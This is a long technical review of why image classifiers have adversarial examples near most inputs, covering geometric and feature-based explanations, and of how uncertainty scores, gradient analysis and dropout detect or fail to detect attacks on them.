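Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so numerous that almost every input has one nearby. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A random draw from the number line has zero probability of hitting a rational number, yet every point has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin use this principle to define a toy classifier that errs on the rational numbers. It would pass any random test and still have an error next to every input. They object that nobody has explained why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

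The comparison can't be literally true of a network, because a network's scores change continuously with the input. Every correctly classified input with a positive logit gap therefore has a small ball of correctly classified inputs around it. A weaker version, with small separate pockets near each image, is still possible, but Szegedy and colleagues' results on MNIST count against it. They attacked linear classifiers as well as networks, and a linear classifier can't have such pockets because each class occupies a single convex region. Yet a root-mean-square change of 0.062 per pixel fooled one of these classifiers on every training image, close to the 0.058 needed for a network with two hidden layers. When they enlarged the changes for three networks from about 0.06 to 0.1, every enlarged change still fooled the network it was made for, whereas a small pocket would have ended before then.

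Paiton and colleagues claim to refute the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, along with a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. Their evidence is that they found 50 orthogonal directions with a nearby boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. A sample of 100 is enough for a claim about typical images, because if more than 3% of images lacked these directions, a random sample of that size would have at least a 95% chance of including one. Stopping at 50 directions is not a serious problem either, because the search looks first for the directions in which the boundary is closest.

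But each of the 50 directions could lead to its own pocket, so the samples taken between the directions matter more. A random mixture of the 50 directions would usually miss a narrow pocket or spike, and the distance to the boundary would then change abruptly. It mostly changed smoothly. This evidence has two gaps. Paiton and colleagues left out samples that lay beyond the allowed pixel range, and they located the boundary along each line by repeated halving, which can skip over a thin region of errors closer to the image. The measurements are therefore good evidence that pockets and spikes are not the usual form of adversarial examples, but they can't show that none exist.

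### Many small weights

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the boundary's closeness to linearity, because small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every input value by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, each shift adds about 0.00004 to the score, and together they add 0.12. At the usual limit of 8/255, they add 0.96. If the signs of the shifts were random at that same limit, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical change in the score would be about 0.017.

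If each of an input's n values shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size of m, a linear classifier's score changes by εmn. The maximum norm of the change stays at ε however many values there are. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and an average weight size of 0.01, a shift of 8/255 per value moves the score by about 47.

The second part of the argument is that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers near an input. Engineers choose components that are linear over wide ranges because such components make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an attack that uses the gradient only once usually succeeds, whereas it should often fail if networks were strongly nonlinear. With a budget of 0.1, the attack made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence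 of 96.6% in the wrong answer.

The score is also a sum of n terms, so it too may grow with n, which would weaken this argument. As in the linear example of the first section, the shift per value needed to reach the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A small shift is therefore enough only if the score is small compared with that sum.

The size of the shift an attacker needs depends on how the weights relate to the data. Suppose the pixel values are centred on zero, with a typical size of 0.25. If they are unrelated to the weights, the terms in the score mostly cancel, and the score grows only as √n. The attacker then needs a shift of about 0.0045 per value on CIFAR-10, slightly more than one 8-bit step, and 0.0006 on ImageNet. But training aligns the weights with the data. If this raises the score to a tenth of its highest possible value, the score and the effect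 of the attack both grow in proportion to n, so the attacker needs a shift of 0.025 at any image size.

High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough on their own. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the same problem, citing experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues note that deep networks, unlike linear classifiers, can represent functions that stay constant around every training point and still give different points different classes. They therefore also need to explain why training doesn't find such functions, and they suggest that more linear functions are easier to train.

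### A tilted boundary

A classifier's boundary near an input is a mistake only if the true boundary between the classes is farther away. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this precise when the classifier and the true rule are both linear. Adversarial examples exist if the input's margin under the true rule is larger than its margin under the classifier. If the two rules were identical, any change that crossed the classifier's boundary would also change the correct answer.

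Tanay and Griffin propose that training leaves the classifier's boundary tilted relative to the true one. Suppose that x₁ is either 1 or −1 for every training input and determines the class, while x₂ varies only between −0.01 and 0.01 and is irrelevant. The rule "x₁ is positive" puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from the input (1, 0). The rule "x₁ + 10x₂ is positive" also classifies every training input correctly, because x₂ varies so little that 10x₂ stays between −0.1 and 0.1. But its boundary is tilted 84° from the first and is only 0.10 from (1, 0).

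The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) summarises the resulting prediction that adversarial examples should occur mainly along directions in which the data vary little. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' finding that adversarial changes lie disproportionately in shared directions along which photographs differ little.

Tanay and Griffin also speculate that the tilt is a form of overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training data. If so, *regularisation* should help. It adds a penalty to the training loss that favours simpler solutions, such as smaller weights. In the example above, a penalty on the weights would favour the untilted rule. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests of linear classifiers on MNIST, the strongest weight penalty increased the change needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow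 and colleagues report that other general methods against overfitting, including dropout (switching off random units during training) and averaging several models, did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

One reply is that these methods penalise complexity in general, while the tilt is in specific directions. The weight on x₂ in the example is harmful only because x₂ hardly varies, and a general penalty also shrinks the useful weight on x₁.

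### Directions the data never take

In the tilting example the data vary slightly in the harmful direction, but real images may not vary at all in many directions. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a smooth, usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) bases its explanation on the *codimension*, which is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus that of the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if they lay on a 30-dimensional manifold, the codimension would be 3,042.

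A classifier can label every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it. To resist all changes up to some length, it has to be correct throughout a tube of that radius around the manifold. The tube has the full n dimensions, so classifying all of it correctly is a much bigger task than classifying the manifold correctly. According to this account, the closest boundary should lie in a direction that leaves the manifold, and vulnerability should increase with codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observed this increase. Godfrey and colleagues cite their work and another study as both finding that, when data lie on a manifold, adversarial examples tend to lie at right angles to it.

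Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also use this picture to explain why adversarial training leaves errors. Adversarial training protects balls around the training points, and these may fill very little of the tube. They calculate the share for a flat sheet with training points on a regular grid, spaced so that the balls just cover the sheet. For a two-dimensional sheet, their formula shows that the balls fill at most π/n of the tube's volume, or 0.1% when n is 3,072. For a ten-dimensional sheet and the same n, the share is at most about 4 in a trillion.

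These tiny shares overstate the problem. In high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, where the balls only just fall short. Every point in the tube is within one radius of the sheet, and the nearest point on the sheet is within one radius of a training point. By Pythagoras, balls with a radius only 41% larger would cover the entire tube. The theory also assumes that a classifier may do anything outside the balls, while a real network usually extends what it has learned to nearby points. Adversarial training protects most new test images, which it could not do if networks didn't generalize in this way.

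In the flat-sheet example, the number of training points needed depends heavily on the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example. For two parallel k-dimensional sheets, a learner that is right only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier to protect the same tube, which is at least 32 times as many when k is 10.

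In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir and colleagues propose that training first brings the decision boundary close to the image manifold and then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that each training image ends up on the correct side. They illustrate this with a network trained on red and blue points arranged in a chessboard pattern on a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. They plot the network's boundary as hills and valleys over the sheet. A short step up or down from the sheet can cross the boundary, while reaching the other colour along the sheet takes a longer step.

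Shamir and colleagues complain that the earlier ideas don't give a simple, testable explanation. Theirs predicts that the boundary runs almost parallel to the manifold near every image. But this is hard to test on photographs because nobody has an exact description of their manifold, so researchers can only estimate which directions leave it.

### Errors on the data manifold itself

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial examples lie only off the data manifold, using artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. One class was a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other was a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it correctly classified all 20 million new points they tested it on.

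They then attacked the network, returning the altered point to its own sphere after each step so that its correct class could not change. They still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of only 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors.

The explanation is *concentration of measure*, which means that in high dimensions almost all of a sphere lies close to any set that covers a modest part of it. On a sphere of radius 1, a single coordinate of a random point has a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points therefore lie in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction one picks as north. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around a pole. But even a cap that covers only 1% of the sphere extends to within 0.10 of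 the equator, so the average point is about 0.10 away from an error.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any classifier on this dataset, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) ÷ √n,

where μ is the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. Even an error rate of 1 in 10 million allows an average distance of only 0.23. To double the distance that a 1% error rate allows, the classifier has to reduce its errors to about 1 in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs and found average distances close to this limit wherever they could measure the error rate.

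The theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable, because it does not rule out a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues built a network whose boundary is always an *ellipsoid*, a stretched sphere, with 500 numbers that control its shape. It makes no errors if all 500 are between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network met this condition and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 numbers were outside the range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The effects of the numbers that were too high and too low cancelled out for almost every input, but an attacker could find the rare inputs where they didn't.

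In another run, they started this network with all 500 numbers in the correct range and trained it further. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training minimizes the average loss, which can increase the loss on a few rare inputs.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, which leaves only one dimension for moving off the manifold. The two accounts describe errors in different places, on and off the manifold, so both can be true. The sphere experiment does show that adversarial examples don't always lie off the manifold. It also shows that errors can be close to ordinary inputs without the low-variance directions that the tilting account relies on, since the data on the spheres vary equally in all directions.

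### Do the theorems cover photographs?

On the spheres, a network can significantly increase the distance to its errors only by making fewer of them. In Paiton and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 networks, however, the adversarially trained network resisted attacks much better than the ordinary one, even though it made more errors on unchanged images. This could not have happened if the ordinary network's errors were already as far away as its error rate allowed, so ordinary image classifiers are well short of any such limit.

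Other theorems go further and show that, for some kinds of data, every classifier must have a boundary close to most inputs. Shafahi and colleagues' *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) relates vulnerability to the number of input values, the size of the change the attacker can make and, most importantly, the distribution of the data.

The simplest case is data spread evenly through the cube of all possible images. If a classifier divides the cube into ten classes of equal volume, at most 5.6% of inputs can be more than 0.5 from the boundary, however many dimensions there are. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the section on noise, because applying Φ to a standard normal value gives a uniform value between 0 and 1 and multiplies distances by at most 0.4.

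Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network still classified 65% of images correctly after they searched for errors within 0.5. Their search may have missed some errors, but it would have had to miss most of them for the true figure to be 5.6%. Photographs don't fill the cube evenly, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, while a random point in the cube looks like static. If neighbouring pixels determined just half of the 3,072 values to within 0.1, photographs would occupy less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. The more tightly the data are packed, the less a theorem of this kind can guarantee, because a classifier's boundaries can lie in the empty space between classes.

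Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi prove a related result in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) for images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise. This assumption is more realistic because it allows the images to lie on a thin manifold. Suppose that moving the noise by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L, and that a classifier assigns half of the images to each of two classes. Then at least half of the images are within 0.67L of the boundary.

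The result here depends on L. If there are no realistic images between a cat and a lorry, the function has to change abruptly between them, so L is large and the limit no longer forces the boundary to be close. If the function instead passes through a series of blends, some of them will lie near the boundary under any rule, including the correct one.

### How far training can move the boundary

The best results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the boundary doesn't have to lie so close to ordinary inputs. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, but the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison classified about three quarters of the images correctly under the same attacks. Its remaining errors don't show how robust a classifier can be, because they could come from the training method, the amount of data or some real ambiguity in small, blurry photographs.

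One reason is that no boundary can be as far as possible from the data in every norm at once. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, the best boundary in the Euclidean norm is a third sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary in the maximum norm has a different shape. By their formula, it comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere at some points in 500 dimensions, and this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions, n, grows.

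Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain the uneven robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against attacks in the maximum norm. Its accuracy fell to 35% under Euclidean attacks and to 0% under attacks that change only a few pixels but by any amount. They argue that the network learned what it was trained to do, though some researchers called this overfitting.

### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

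Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), suggest that the boundary may lie close to ordinary inputs because classifiers use *non-robust features*, real patterns in images that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not a person would notice it. The earlier explanations instead treat the nearby boundary as an error or a limit of the space.

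A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose 1,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter than average in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. A single pixel identifies the right class only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 1,000 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.02 (about five 8-bit steps) toward the other class reverses the pattern and cuts accuracy to 0.1%. On this account, training puts weight on many faint signals because together they improve accuracy. Linearity then does harm because the same weighted sum also adds up the attacker's small changes.

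The main evidence is that a classifier can learn from adversarial examples alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training images would all look mislabelled, yet the new network could classify ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The adversarial changes must therefore have carried information useful for classifying real images.

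*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* mentions a variant that complicates this conclusion, in which a classifier is trained on random noise crafted so that an existing network confidently assigns it to a class. The new classifier may be copying the existing network's behaviour rather than finding patterns in images. Even so, the copied behaviour would be useless on ordinary images unless the existing network was responding to real features of those images.

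The account also explains why making a network more robust lowers its accuracy. A network that ignores fragile patterns loses the information in them. This fits Bunzel's finding that defended CIFAR-10 models had lower clean accuracy. However, adversarial examples can occur without fragile patterns. They occur on the concentric spheres, where the classes differ only in radius, which is a robust feature because the spheres are 0.3 apart.

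In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the directions for different features overlap. Suppose 400 features each overlap by 0.05 with the direction for "frog". Raising each of them by only 0.05 then raises "frog" by 1. Many small contributions again add up, here across hidden features rather than pixels. Their evidence comes mainly from toy models, so it is unclear how much of the vulnerability superposition can explain in large image classifiers.

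### Telling the explanations apart

Godfrey and colleagues compared several theories with their measurements of attackers confined to random subspaces. The linear account correctly predicts how much larger a change such an attacker needs to make to the input. The formula they derive from Shafahi and colleagues' work predicts no increase in either the Euclidean or the maximum norm. Under that formula, an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions would do as well as one with access to all of them, but in the measurements this limit makes the necessary change about ten times longer in the Euclidean norm. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because the formula comes from a chain of inequalities meant to show that adversarial examples are common, not how their number changes.

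They take the match as support for the linear account. But the same penalty would appear near any roughly flat boundary, whatever brought it close to the input. The boundary could be tilted, run along the image manifold or be built from fragile features. The result therefore supports local flatness but gives little evidence of why the boundary is so close.

Transfer between networks is a better test of whether the cause is overfitting or real patterns in the data. Networks trained on different images should share nearby boundaries if those boundaries come from real patterns, but not if they are accidents of a particular training set. Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. They then enlarged each network's adversarial changes to 0.1 per pixel and tried them on the other networks. Between the two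 networks trained on the same images, 96% to 98% of the changes transferred, compared with 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%.

Both causes therefore seem to contribute. The networks share far more weaknesses than expected by chance even when they have no training images in common, and they share more when trained on the same data. These were small networks trained on handwritten digits, so the relative importance of the two causes may differ for photographs.

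Paiton and colleagues noticed that after adversarial training, the changes needed to fool their networks looked more meaningful. When a network mistook boats for cars, for example, the altered images had acquired shapes like wheels. One would expect this if training had pushed the boundary further away in many of the directions that leave the manifold, or had stopped the network from relying on many of the fragile patterns. The nearest remaining boundary would then lie towards images that really do resemble another class. Some of these changes also left the image clearly recognisable, so the network's boundary still did not match a person's.

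## What the local surface says about uncertainty

The decision boundary of an ordinary classifier runs close to most images, including many that the classifier gets right with high confidence. Several methods try to identify which answers to distrust by using the scores and gradients around an input. Softmax confidence, distance to the boundary, and the probability that the answer is wrong are different quantities that are easy to confuse.

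### Confidence, distance and error

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 2 at each of two inputs. Its softmax confidence is 88% at both, because with two classes confidence depends only on the gap. If the gradient of the gap has length 1 at the first input and 20 at the second, dividing the gap by the gradient's length gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 2 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

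*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats the distance to the boundary as proportional to the largest logit. A similar relation holds for a two-class linear classifier, where the gradient is the same everywhere and the distance is proportional to the gap between the logits. But the paper's assumption fails for the two inputs above. Adding 5 to every logit would also raise the largest one without moving the boundary. The paper's claim that softmax confidence saturates away from the boundary is sounder. Gaps of 8 and 12 both give a confidence above 99.9%, although the input with the larger gap may be much farther from the boundary.

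The distances of 2 and 0.1 are first-order estimates, which assume that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. If the slope of 1 steepens by 10 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.54 away instead of 2. If the slope of 20 fades steadily to zero over the first 0.1, the gap is still 1 at the distance where the estimate puts the boundary. Gradient masking can also make the estimate meaningless.

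We need labelled examples to estimate a classifier's probability of error, because neither its confidence nor an input's distance from the decision boundary gives that probability. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 12% of the inputs to which it gives 88% confidence, so its confidence is accurate on average. The error rate might still be 2% for the half of these inputs farther from the boundary and 22% for the closer half. Distance would then add information to confidence, but it would add none if the error rate were 12% in both halves.

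### Do errors lie closer to the boundary?

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether distance to the decision boundary, measured in the maximum norm, predicts an image classifier's mistakes. In one ordinary network, the median distance was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. In an adversarially trained network of the same design, the medians were 0.0033 and 0.00049. A distance of 0.0005 is typical of a mistake in the adversarially trained network but about three times the typical distance of a mistake in the ordinary one. A distance is therefore informative only when compared with the distances of other inputs to the same network.

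A common measure of such a score is its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. The table compares the two scores on the same networks.

| Images and network | Softmax confidence | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
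| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

Distance does better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, about equally well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, and worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Training should have favoured distance, because Yan and Weng trained all of these networks to keep the boundary far from correctly classified images and close to misclassified ones. The decline may occur because their search follows a single gradient, which may not lead to the nearest of 999 rival classes.

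A rough estimate of the distance can be enough, because the score only has to put inputs in the right order. On CIFAR-10, a first-order estimate from a single gradient reached an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.958 to 0.965 for searches that took 14 to 137 times as long. The effect of adversarial training is less clear. It left the distance score's AUROC almost unchanged at about 0.83 in one comparison, but raised it from 0.926 to 0.955 in another, on a different network.

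The distance to the boundary measures sensitivity to the worst change, and sensitivity to harmless changes seems less useful for predicting errors. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) altered images in six mild ways, such as a slight blur or a rotation of two degrees, and measured how far the logits moved. Among images with similar logit gaps, the size of that shift predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Images with a small gap changed class more often and were misclassified more often, but the gap already provides that information without any altered copies.

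### Noisy data and limited knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain for different reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, however many tosses they have seen, and a badly written digit may be a 1 or a 7. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, as when an input resembles nothing in the training set. More data would reduce this kind of uncertainty.

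An input near a decision boundary may have aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or neither. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should lie near the boundary between them, and its uncertainty is aleatoric. In a region with few training examples, the boundary may be close only because the data didn't determine its position, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. But for Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network, nearly all the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images were close to a boundary, and most of them can't have been ambiguous or unfamiliar.

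An input can also be unfamiliar without being near a boundary. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out that a score comparing the predicted class with its rivals misses inputs in a sparsely populated region where one class still dominates. Its method therefore adds a second score for how well the predicted class's training examples support the input. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tried a simple version of this idea, measuring how far an image's internal features were from the centre of each class. Adding that distance to the softmax confidence did not help detect errors. The two scores overlapped, with a rank correlation of about 0.39, and the rest of the distance score may have been mostly noise. A better measure of distance might still help.

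*CUPID* (2026) uses another gradient, that of the network's output with respect to its weights, to detect limited knowledge. The argument is that small changes to the weights should hardly affect the output for a familiar input, so a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar one. A small gradient is weaker evidence that the input is familiar if the output is a softmax probability. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit gap, so at 99.99% confidence it is about one ten-thousandth of the logit gap's gradient, whether the answer is right or wrong.

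### Disagreement under dropout

Dropout normally switches off random units only during training. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, leave it on afterwards, so that a network gives slightly different probabilities each time it classifies the same image. They measure disagreement between these runs by the *mutual information*:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

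Suppose every run gives two classes 50% each. The average prediction and each run's prediction both have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If half the runs instead give 99% to one class and the other half give 99% to the other, the average prediction and its entropy stay the same, so that entropy alone can't be used to distinguish the two cases. But each run's prediction now has an entropy of only 0.06, and the mutual information rises to 0.64. This indicates epistemic uncertainty, because the individual predictions are confident but conflict with one another.

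Smith and Gal checked this on blends of two MNIST digits. Some blends averaged the pixels, producing images unlike any real digit. Others came from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and looked like plausible but ambiguous digits. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information peaked only for the pixel averages.

They then attacked a network that tells cats from dogs, running it 20 times per image, and measured how often an attacked image got a higher uncertainty score than an unattacked one (the AUROC). A many-step attack changed the predicted class of 90% of images. Mutual information detected this attack with an AUROC of 0.73, but entropy scored 0.07 because the network was usually more confident about attacked images than unattacked ones. Flagging the most confident images would have scored 0.93, but an attacker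 could defeat that rule by stopping sooner. Against a one-step attack, mutual information scored 0.56, which fell to 0.50 when they counted only the attacks that changed the predicted class. None of the attacks tried to lower the mutual information.

Mutual information can be easy to lower. It can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so it must be low when that prediction is confident. If the runs give one class 99.9% on average, the entropy is 0.008, and the mutual information can be no higher. An attack that makes the network confident enough in the wrong class therefore keeps both measures low, so neither reveals it.

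The network can also be confident when it should be uncertain on inputs that no attack produced. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder to map MNIST images onto a plane and computed the mutual information at every point. It was high in many places far from the training data, as it should be, but in other large regions the decoded images were nonsense and the network confidently classified them as digits. They attribute these gaps in uncertainty to dropout, which samples only small variations on one set of weights. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random initialization, removed some of the gaps.

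### The size of confident regions

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the input space a network confidently assigns to each class. For each target class, they took a training image from a different class, drew a random subspace through it, and searched that subspace for a point where the target class has a probability of at least 50%. Two flat subspaces of an n-dimensional space normally meet if their dimensions add up to at least n, as a line and a plane do in ordinary space. If the search first succeeds reliably at dimension m, the confident region has an effective dimension of about n − m.

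On a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, the region of confidently classified inputs had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions for every class. Searching a random subspace of fewer than 72 dimensions around a training image was therefore enough to find an input that the network confidently assigned to any other chosen class. The search sets no limit on the size of the change, so these are not adversarial directions in the earlier sense. Photographs vary in far fewer dimensions than the confident regions do, so most of a confident region must consist of images unlike the training images, which makes high confidence poor evidence that an input is familiar.

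Fort and colleagues found that confident regions grew with the size of the training set and the width of the network, and that networks with larger regions were more accurate on noisy and corrupted images, so large confident regions are not in themselves a defect. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were an exception because they were more accurate than single networks but had confident regions with fewer dimensions. In two-dimensional slices, each network had long, narrow confident regions, but these pointed in different directions and disappeared in the average. This would explain why combining dropout networks filled some of the gaps that Smith and Gal found. Combining networks offers less protection against attackers, because an adversarial example that transfers between networks can fool several members of an ensemble at once.

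### Comparing the gradients of all classes

The dimension of a confident region describes a whole network, whereas *geometric gradient analysis* gives each input its own score. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (2021). It is based on the idea that training leaves correctly classified images at a local minimum of the loss for the predicted class, so the downhill direction at nearby points should lead back towards the image. The researchers tested this on MNIST with 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Around correctly classified images, the downhill directions were nearly at right angles to the path back to the image when the noise was small, and pointed back more clearly as the noise grew. Around misclassified images, they varied much more, as they would near a saddle point, where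 the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

Schwinn and colleagues also claim to prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, this test identifies local minima exactly, but this is not quite true. The function t⁴(2 + sin(1/t)) has its minimum at zero, yet ever finer ripples around it give the slope the wrong sign at points arbitrarily close to zero. The detector doesn't depend on this result. The researchers recognised that an attack could move an image into a minimum for the wrong class, so they based the detector on how the gradients for different classes relate to one another.

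One method computes the input gradient of the loss for each class, with that class treated as correct, then keeps only the signs of the entries and measures the angles between the resulting vectors. If the network is almost certain of class A, the loss gradient for a rival class is nearly equal to the gradient of the gap between A's logit and the rival's, which is at right angles to their boundary if the boundary is flat. The method therefore compares the directions of A's boundaries with different rivals. These directions are similar when A's logit has by far the largest gradient. For example, if all the logits' gradients are at right angles to each other, the cosine of the angle between two gap gradients is 0.9 when A's gradient is three times as long as the others, and 0.5 when all are equally long.

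The detector summarises these cosines in ten statistics and learns what is normal from correctly classified training images. Schwinn and colleagues set its threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified images. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 93% of successful attacks both when they stopped at the boundary and when they continued until they reached high confidence. A threshold on softmax confidence caught 97.5% of the attacks that stopped at the boundary but none of the high-confidence ones.

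### Calm surfaces around wrong answers

The objection to all scores based on an input's surroundings is that an attacker can move the input past the boundary and into a region where the wrong class dominates. The input above has a gap of 2, a gradient of length 20 and a distance of 0.1 to the boundary. If the slope stays the same and the attacker moves the input by 0.5, the wrong class leads by 8. The confidence rises from 88% to 99.97% and the distance to the boundary grows from 0.1 to 0.4, so the altered input looks safer than the original by both measures.

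In experiments, classifiers are often more confident about attacked images than clean ones. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks and tested whether low softmax confidence separates attacked images from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.37 for attacks with a budget of 2/255 and fell to 0.02 at 8/255, which means that at the larger budget the networks were nearly always more confident about the attacked image. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports a similar tendency in CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. On most of 16 datasets, attacks lowered the entropy of its predictions while making them wrong.

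Uncertainty sometimes rises under attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a dropout network for detecting landmines became much less certain when standard attacks changed its answer. The paper demonstrates this on example images, and the attacks were not designed to produce a confident wrong answer across the dropout runs.

Wrong answers can also be stable without an attack. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans in which only 8% of the images showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and tested them on a set in which a quarter did. One of these networks was right on 63% of the test scans but kept its answer under 91% of the mild changes. It recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its answers on the ones it missed were as stable as its other answers. Correcting the networks' scores for the different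 class frequencies raised the average share of drusen scans they recognised from 14% to 53%. You can't tell from the surface around a scan that the training set had the wrong mixture of diseases.

### Several measures at once

A common reply is that it is harder for an attacker to satisfy several measures at once than only to produce a confident wrong answer. But according to Smith and Gal, when Carlini and Wagner attacked ten early detection methods in 2017, only one, based on dropout uncertainty, held up even partly.

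Schwinn and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own detector that tries to change an image's predicted class while keeping the rival classes' gradients aligned. On CIFAR-10, it changed the class of 1,354 of 10,000 images, and the detector caught 70% of those, leaving about 410 undetected errors. They take this as a sign that the two goals conflict. But a simpler attack that aimed at a particular wrong class changed the class of every image and escaped detection on about 970. Since the adaptive attack did worse than the simpler one, it did not find the detector's weak point, and its result is little evidence of how the detector would fare against a better attack. They invite other researchers to try to build one.

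Kalita and Singh ran a more informative test, because they varied how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding detection. Their detector checks whether an image's class and confidence remain stable under the six mild changes, so the attacker tries to make the network's answer both wrong and stable under those changes.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that change the class | AUROC of the detector |
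|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest weight, attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but few of the attacks still change the class. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely achieve both aims. At the middle setting, though, with a budget of 8/255, the attacker keeps most of their success while the detector drops to 0.67, not far above guessing. Kalita and Singh also limited the attack to 20 steps and a single objective, and did not try stronger attacks. However, the detector's score still separated the attacked images that the network got wrong from those it got right, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at every setting.

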